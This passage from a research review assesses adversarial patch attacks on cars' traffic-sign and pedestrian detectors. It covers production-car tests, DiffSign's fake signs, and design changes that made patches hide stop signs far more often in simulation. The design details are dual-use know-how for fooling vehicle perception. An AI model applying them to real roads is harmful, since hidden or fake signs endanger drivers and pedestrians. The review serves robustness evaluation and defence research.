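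The cars' detectors therefore seem to differ in how well they resist these patches. The difference could come from better design, different training images or a poor match with the surrogate models, and the test can't separate these causes. As with any transfer attack, a car that resisted these patches might still fail against a patch made for its own detector.

The low speed probably made hiding harder too. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 m at 5 mph, and about two at 35 mph. Three of the cars could memorise a sign within one second, so they had at least 13 chances to detect it at 5 mph but might have had only two at 35 mph. With $x=0.5$, the formula gives a hiding rate of about 0.01% for 13 segments and 25% for two. A faster car also needs more distance to brake, so tests at 5 mph, though safer and easier to repeat, may greatly understate the risk at normal road speeds.

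The effect of the bright sun is harder to predict because it gives the camera a sharper view of both the patch and the sign, and it is unclear which matters more. The team kept the light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux, the level of a clear afternoon, so the results may not hold at dusk, in rain or at night.

### Later tests with production cars

A different kind of attack did much better in a more recent test on production cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that a detector mistakes for a sign. Some look like graffiti or contain figures such as a ghost or a robot. The team included members of the Irvine group, so this isn't a fully independent check of the earlier work.

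The researchers optimised the pictures on YOLO v5, printed them as 60 cm posters and drove two cars from leading brands past them. The detector classified one picture as a 5 km/h speed-limit sign and another as a children-crossing sign. The team placed the posters ahead of the car or off to the side and made ten passes for each scenario. After each pass, they drove away and made sure the car's memory was clear. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of passes.

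This fits the prediction that appearing attacks are easier at system level, but it is a weak test. In the team's sunny outdoor tests, the speed-limit picture had fooled YOLO v5 in 97.7% of frames. A patch that strong should nearly always succeed on a similar detector, even without memorisation. The attack and the cars also differed from those in the hiding test. A better comparison would use hiding and appearing patches that succeed in a similar share of frames, and test them on the same car.

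The car test also had no control picture made without adversarial optimisation, so a car might have displayed a false sign simply because the picture resembled one. In digital tests on YOLO v5, the team's unoptimised pictures succeeded less than 1% of the time, but the cars' models might respond differently.

An appearing attack also has to work early enough to affect driving. In a simulation by Ma and colleagues, their stop-sign picture made the car stop in all ten runs, but an appearing patch from the SIB team never did. The SIB patch had fooled YOLO v3, the detector it was designed to attack, in 98.6% of digital test images. The researchers say it failed in the simulation because the system recognised it only at short distances, which left too little time to react. One late detection might put a false sign on the dashboard without making the car stop.

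Some tests involve production cars but not the cars' own sign recognition. In *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), a Tesla Model Y carried a dashcam whose video went to a computer running academic models. The attack, which used fluorescent ink and an ultraviolet lamp, hid signs from YOLOv3 in 91.59% of frames at 200 lux but only 31.48% at 3,000 lux. These results show how the attack performs on moving video, but not whether a Tesla would display the sign.

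The publicity for the four-car test was more alarming than its results. UC Irvine (2025) announced that stickers could confuse self-driving vehicles and cause "unpredictable and possibly hazardous operations". The test used ordinary consumer cars, and the patches hid signs from only one function of one car. The announcement also quotes Ningfei Wang as saying that faking a stop sign was "much easier than we expected". That conclusion follows from memorisation and the formulas, not from the four-car test, where every patch was meant to hide a sign.

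Wang, Xie and colleagues told the manufacturers what they had found, but mentioned no reply in their conference presentation. To avoid identifying the manufacturer of the vulnerable car, they published a list of five models that included one they hadn't tested. Ma and colleagues also concealed the brands of the cars they fooled. Concealing this information makes the weakness harder to exploit, but it also prevents other researchers from repeating the tests on the same cars or checking whether a software update has fixed the problem.

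## Could stronger attacks bring the success rates back up?

Stronger attacks have already recovered much of the lost success rate in some tests. Redesigned versions of RP2 and FTE made a simulated car run stop signs in tests where the original patches never fooled it. In 2025, an attack built with an image generator fooled detectors on which an older attack almost always failed. There is less evidence about the newest detectors, because most of the stronger hiding attacks either aimed to hide people or targeted YOLO versions up to YOLOv5.

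### What a failed attack can show

A failed attack is ambiguous. As Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, point out, either the model is robust or the attack was too weak to find a weakness that exists. If $S(a)$ is the success rate of attack $a$, and $A$ contains every attack the rules allow (for example, any pattern covering up to 20% of the sign), the detector's true vulnerability is

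$$V=\max_{a\in A}S(a)$$

A team that tries three attacks and measures 10%, 15% and 30% knows only that $V$ is at least about 30%.

Even the highest success rate among several attacks can understate the threat. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends counting the best attack for each image. If one patch hides half of all stop signs and another hides the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them could hide every sign.

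Research on image classifiers shows that failed attacks can be misleading. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that new attacks evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial images, and that seven of nine defences at a 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients, which give the attacker's optimisation no useful direction. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then broke thirteen more defences, even though the defences' developers had tried to adapt their own attacks to them. Adversarial training has held up better than most defences.

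Ordinary sign detectors aren't designed to resist attacks, so this history doesn't mean that stronger attacks will raise every low patch success rate. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is more relevant here. It warns that an attack's default settings may work poorly on a new model because researchers tuned them on existing ones.

Patch defences for object detectors have similar problems. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* that attacks adapted to a defence could easily bypass some of them, while one called PAD held up well. They attribute PAD's resistance to a complex model that makes attacks hard to optimise. If they are right, a better optimisation method might succeed.

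### A failed replication on YOLO11

*Understanding Object Detection Vulnerabilities in the Age of YOLO v11*, a 2026 student report by Banks, Mkpong-Ruffin and colleagues, describes an attempt to adapt an attack called IPatch to YOLO11. The team used driving images from the BDD100K dataset and simulated different angles and distances. After 1,000 passes through the training images, the patch neither hid objects nor created the intended false ones. The team sees a significant shift in how well such attacks work on modern detectors.

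The result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because IPatch originally attacked segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, rather than object detectors. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes it as a remote patch, which changes the model's predictions in a chosen region elsewhere in the image. The original attack could push each pixel in that region towards the attacker's class. YOLO11 instead scores candidate boxes, so the team had to decide which boxes to attack and how, and a poor choice could make the optimisation fail on any detector.

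The number of epochs doesn't settle the matter either. A program with a faulty loss function can run for 1,000 epochs without getting anywhere.

The most useful check would be to run the same code on an older detector, such as YOLOv3 or YOLOv5, with the same images and patch size. If the attack failed there too, the problem would probably be the code or the adapted method. If it worked on YOLOv5 but not on YOLO11, it would be more plausible that YOLO11 is more robust, though the settings might still suit the older model better.

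Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) offer further checks in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. One tests whether the optimisation has finished by measuring if the loss is still falling noticeably over the last ten steps. Another looks for successes that the software found and then discarded. They found that the four most-used Python attack libraries could return the last pattern they tried even when an earlier one had worked.

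They also recommend removing the limit on how much the attack may change. For a sign detector, this could mean letting the patch cover the whole sign. If the attack still can't hide the sign, it is almost certainly broken. REAP's attacks passed this kind of check, with success rates above 99% when the patch covered the entire sign.

Zimmermann and colleagues devised a stricter test for classifiers, which plants a weakness and checks whether the attack finds it. They keep most of the model but retrain its last layer to give one answer for slightly altered versions of an image and another for versions altered as much as the attack is allowed, so a successful attack must exist. The original attacks failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences, and stronger attacks broke all 11. If an attack fails such a check, that is a good reason to ignore its low success rate, though passing doesn't prove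 the attack is strong enough.

The student team also found that YOLO11 consistently identified the patches as objects such as a "teddy bear" or "person", which points towards a weakness. The patches are flat patterns, and an appearing attack tries to make a detector report something that isn't there. Banks and colleagues instead call these identifications correct and say they spoiled the attack's stealth. An attacker would still need to control which object appears, and a colourful pattern might cause the same mistake without any optimisation.

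### Matching the patch to the road

Wang, Luo and colleagues provide the best evidence that weak attacks explain some of the low rates. After the original RP2, SIB and FTE attacks caused no violations in the main runs of their driving simulation, they redesigned RP2 and FTE. The new design, SysAdv, changes the sign sizes used during optimisation in two ways.

The original attacks chose sign sizes evenly from a range, but a camera on a moving car sees far more small signs than large ones. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s=fL/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. At constant speed, the car spends equal time on each metre of road, so the share of frames with a sign of size $s$ is proportional to

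$$\left|\frac{dD}{ds}\right|=\frac{fL}{s^2}$$

For signs between 30 and 416 pixels wide, the formula puts 75% of the training examples below 100 pixels, compared with 18% if sizes were chosen evenly.

The other change restricts the range to distances that matter for stopping, from the braking distance to roughly the farthest point at which the detector can find a sign without a patch. The patch no longer has to work at distances closer than the braking distance.

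The team printed the new patches, measured detection rates outdoors and used those rates in the same simulation. The table shows how many times in ten runs the car failed to stop, at speeds where it always stopped for a sign without a patch.

| Detector and attack | Speed | Original | New size distribution | Restricted range | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
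| YOLOv3, FTE | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

With both changes, the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. The 10% rate for YOLOv5 at 25 mph also required a penalty for abrupt changes between pixels. Without the penalty, the rate stayed at zero. At 35 mph, the redesigned patch for YOLOv5 caused violations in about 98% of runs across six combinations of tracker and braking settings, compared with 18% for the original.

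The improvement remains after correcting for signs that the detectors would have missed anyway. With that correction, the original patches prevented 14% to 20% of the three detectors' normal detections between 4 and 45 m. By the same calculation, the redesigned RP2 prevented 64% on YOLOv2, and FTE prevented 47% on YOLOv3 and 49% on YOLOv5. The detectors hadn't changed, so the original patches did worse largely because of how those attacks were designed.

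YOLOv5 held up better than YOLOv3 at some distances. Both detected every bare sign from 10 to 20 m, but the redesigned FTE hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 34.7% of frames at 10 to 15 m and from YOLOv5 in only 4.3%. At 15 to 20 m, the rates were 94.0% and 47.2%. YOLOv5 may be more robust, but it can also detect signs from farther away, so its patch had to work over a wider range of sizes.

A stronger attack may also score only slightly higher in a frame-by-frame test. The team applied the same changes to a T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians. On YOLOv5, the pattern's average success rate over the nine distance bands rose only from 53% to 56%, but the share of runs in which the car hit the pedestrian rose from 23% to 80%. The new pattern worked much better at the distances where the car had to react, but less well very close to the car and far away.

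The redesigned patches might still have failed in the four-car test, because an attack failed there if the car displayed the sign at any point before passing it. The redesigned FTE never hid the sign from YOLOv5 at 5 to 10 m unless the team added the smoothness penalty.

### Stronger patches in 2026

Two papers from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in April 2026 introduced stronger patches for ordinary objects and people. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvAD, which optimises one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. It adjusts the weight given to each detector so that the patch doesn't work on only one of them.

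On COCO, AdvAD lowered YOLOv5's mAP to 23.6%, compared with 53.8% for a plain white patch, 58.9% for a grey one and 60.1% for random noise. The pattern therefore had a large effect beyond covering part of each object. But AdvPatch, an older attack made only for YOLOv5, lowered mAP almost as far, to 25.2%. On the PASCAL VOC dataset, AdvPatch was slightly more effective against YOLOv5 than AdvAD.

AdvAD's advantage was larger on SSD, an older one-stage detector that neither attack had used for optimisation. AdvAD lowered mAP to 32.1%, and AdvPatch lowered it to 37.5%. This suggests that using several detectors helps a patch transfer, but the automatic weighting added little. Removing it raised mAP by less than half a point on each of the three detectors.

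The team optimised AdvAD on pictures of people and, in its driving simulation, placed patches on trucks. AdvAD wasn't designed to hide traffic signs, and none of the three detectors is newer than YOLOv5, so the results provide little evidence about whether a similar patch could hide a stop sign from a current model.

The other paper, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), covers newer detectors but tests attacks only on pedestrian detection. It introduces TriPatch, which lowers the detector's confidence, moves its boxes away from the person and interferes with the removal of duplicate boxes. The table shows the mAP remaining under attack, as a percentage. Every detector starts at 100% because the team treated its results on unpatched images as correct.

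| Attack | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 5.7 | 13.9 | 19.7 | 13.4 | 16.2 | 15.8 | 39.4 |
| TriPatch | 0.9 | 12.0 | 18.9 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 28.4 |

YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 look slightly more robust than YOLOv3 against the older attack, AdvPatch, but less robust against the better attack, TriPatch. A test with only AdvPatch would have missed this reversal.

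The comparison doesn't include a plain patch, so some of the loss may come from covering the person. Yan and colleagues also tested their printed patches only at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, much closer than a car usually is to a road sign. Part of the attack may need replacing for YOLOv10 and YOLO26, which don't normally remove duplicate boxes in a separate step.

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues seems to show the opposite trend. Across the attacks they used, average precision for people was 21.7% on YOLOv2, 28.4% on YOLOv3, 46.0% on YOLOv5 and 65.1% on YOLOv7. The rise could reflect more robust detectors, but the averages probably cover different mixes of attacks, since 13 attacks on 11 detectors would have produced 143 patches and the collection contains 94. The mix matters a great deal because average precision was about 34% with AdvPatch and over 70% with two attacks that produce natural-looking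 patches.

The same benchmark also weakens the case that transformers are more robust to patch attacks. Patches optimised on Deformable DETR itself cut its average precision to 4.6%, the lowest of all 11 models, although patches made on other detectors often transfer poorly to it.

### Making a false sign appear

DiffSign, the attack that Ma and colleagues tested on two production cars, is the clearest example of a new attack succeeding where an old one fails. An image generator first makes a picture from a text description, such as a stop sign with a ghost painted on it. The software then repeatedly adjusts the generator's inputs to raise YOLOv5's confidence that the picture is a stop sign. A separate model that compares images with text keeps the ghost visible and makes the word "STOP" less likely to appear.

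The table compares DiffSign with SIB's appearing attack, using the SIB team's original pictures. The digital tests placed each picture on 1,000 street and everyday backgrounds at random sizes and angles. The outdoor test used printed posters that faced the camera on a sunny day, up to 30 m away.

| Detector | SIB, digital | DiffSign, digital | DiffSign, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 98.6% | 92.8% | 94% |
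| YOLOv4 | 0.9% | 78.6% | 64% |
| YOLOv5 | 0.5% | 82.2% | 92% |
| YOLO11 | 3.0% | 84.4% | 81% |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Mask R-CNN | 6.7% | 100% | 98% |
| DETR | 4.3% | 42.0% | 99% |

SIB was optimised on YOLOv3 and DiffSign on YOLOv5, so every other result is a transfer test. DiffSign shows that YOLO11 is vulnerable to appearing attacks, even though it looks almost immune when tested only with SIB. SIB also failed on Mask R-CNN, which is older than the attack, so SIB's failure on YOLO11 is poor evidence that detector design has improved.

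DiffSign has limits too, as its success can depend heavily on the test conditions. Outdoors, it fooled YOLO11 in every frame within 10 m but in only 41% of frames at 20 to 25 m. At night, the stop-sign picture's success rate on YOLOv5 fell to 47.8%, while a picture made to look like a 5 km/h speed-limit sign still reached 96.6%. The results for DETR also differed greatly between digital and outdoor tests.

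The pictures probably transfer well because they keep features that many detectors use to recognise signs. When the team removed the word "STOP" from the description, the attack still succeeded 82% of the time, but only 19% of human participants recognised a stop sign. Removing the shape or colour lowered the success rate more.

Ma and colleagues also tried to rebuild FTE for this comparison, but the original paper didn't give enough detail about its settings. They left out its success rate rather than publish a low figure that might have been due to their own reconstruction.

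Appearing attacks may be harder for newer systems to resist than hiding attacks. A hiding patch has to overcome the parts of the real sign that remain visible, whereas an appearing attack lets the attacker design the whole object. Improvements that help a detector recognise faded, distant or partly covered signs could also make it more likely to mistake an imitation for a real sign. Similarly, lowering the confidence threshold makes real signs harder to hide but false ones easier to create. With spatial memorisation, one false detection can be enough for an appearing attack to succeed.

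This argument is plausible but not established. Nobody has compared hiding and appearing attacks of similar strength across several generations of detectors, and DiffSign's vehicle tests covered only two cars and two kinds of sign. A newer system could also reject false signs by reading their text or checking them against a map.

Filtering out suspicious patterns is difficult when they look like ordinary pictures. NutNet, the best overall defence in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, reduced DiffSign's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of real signs. With NAPGuard, another patch filter, the detector still found 97% of real signs, but DiffSign succeeded 83% of the time.
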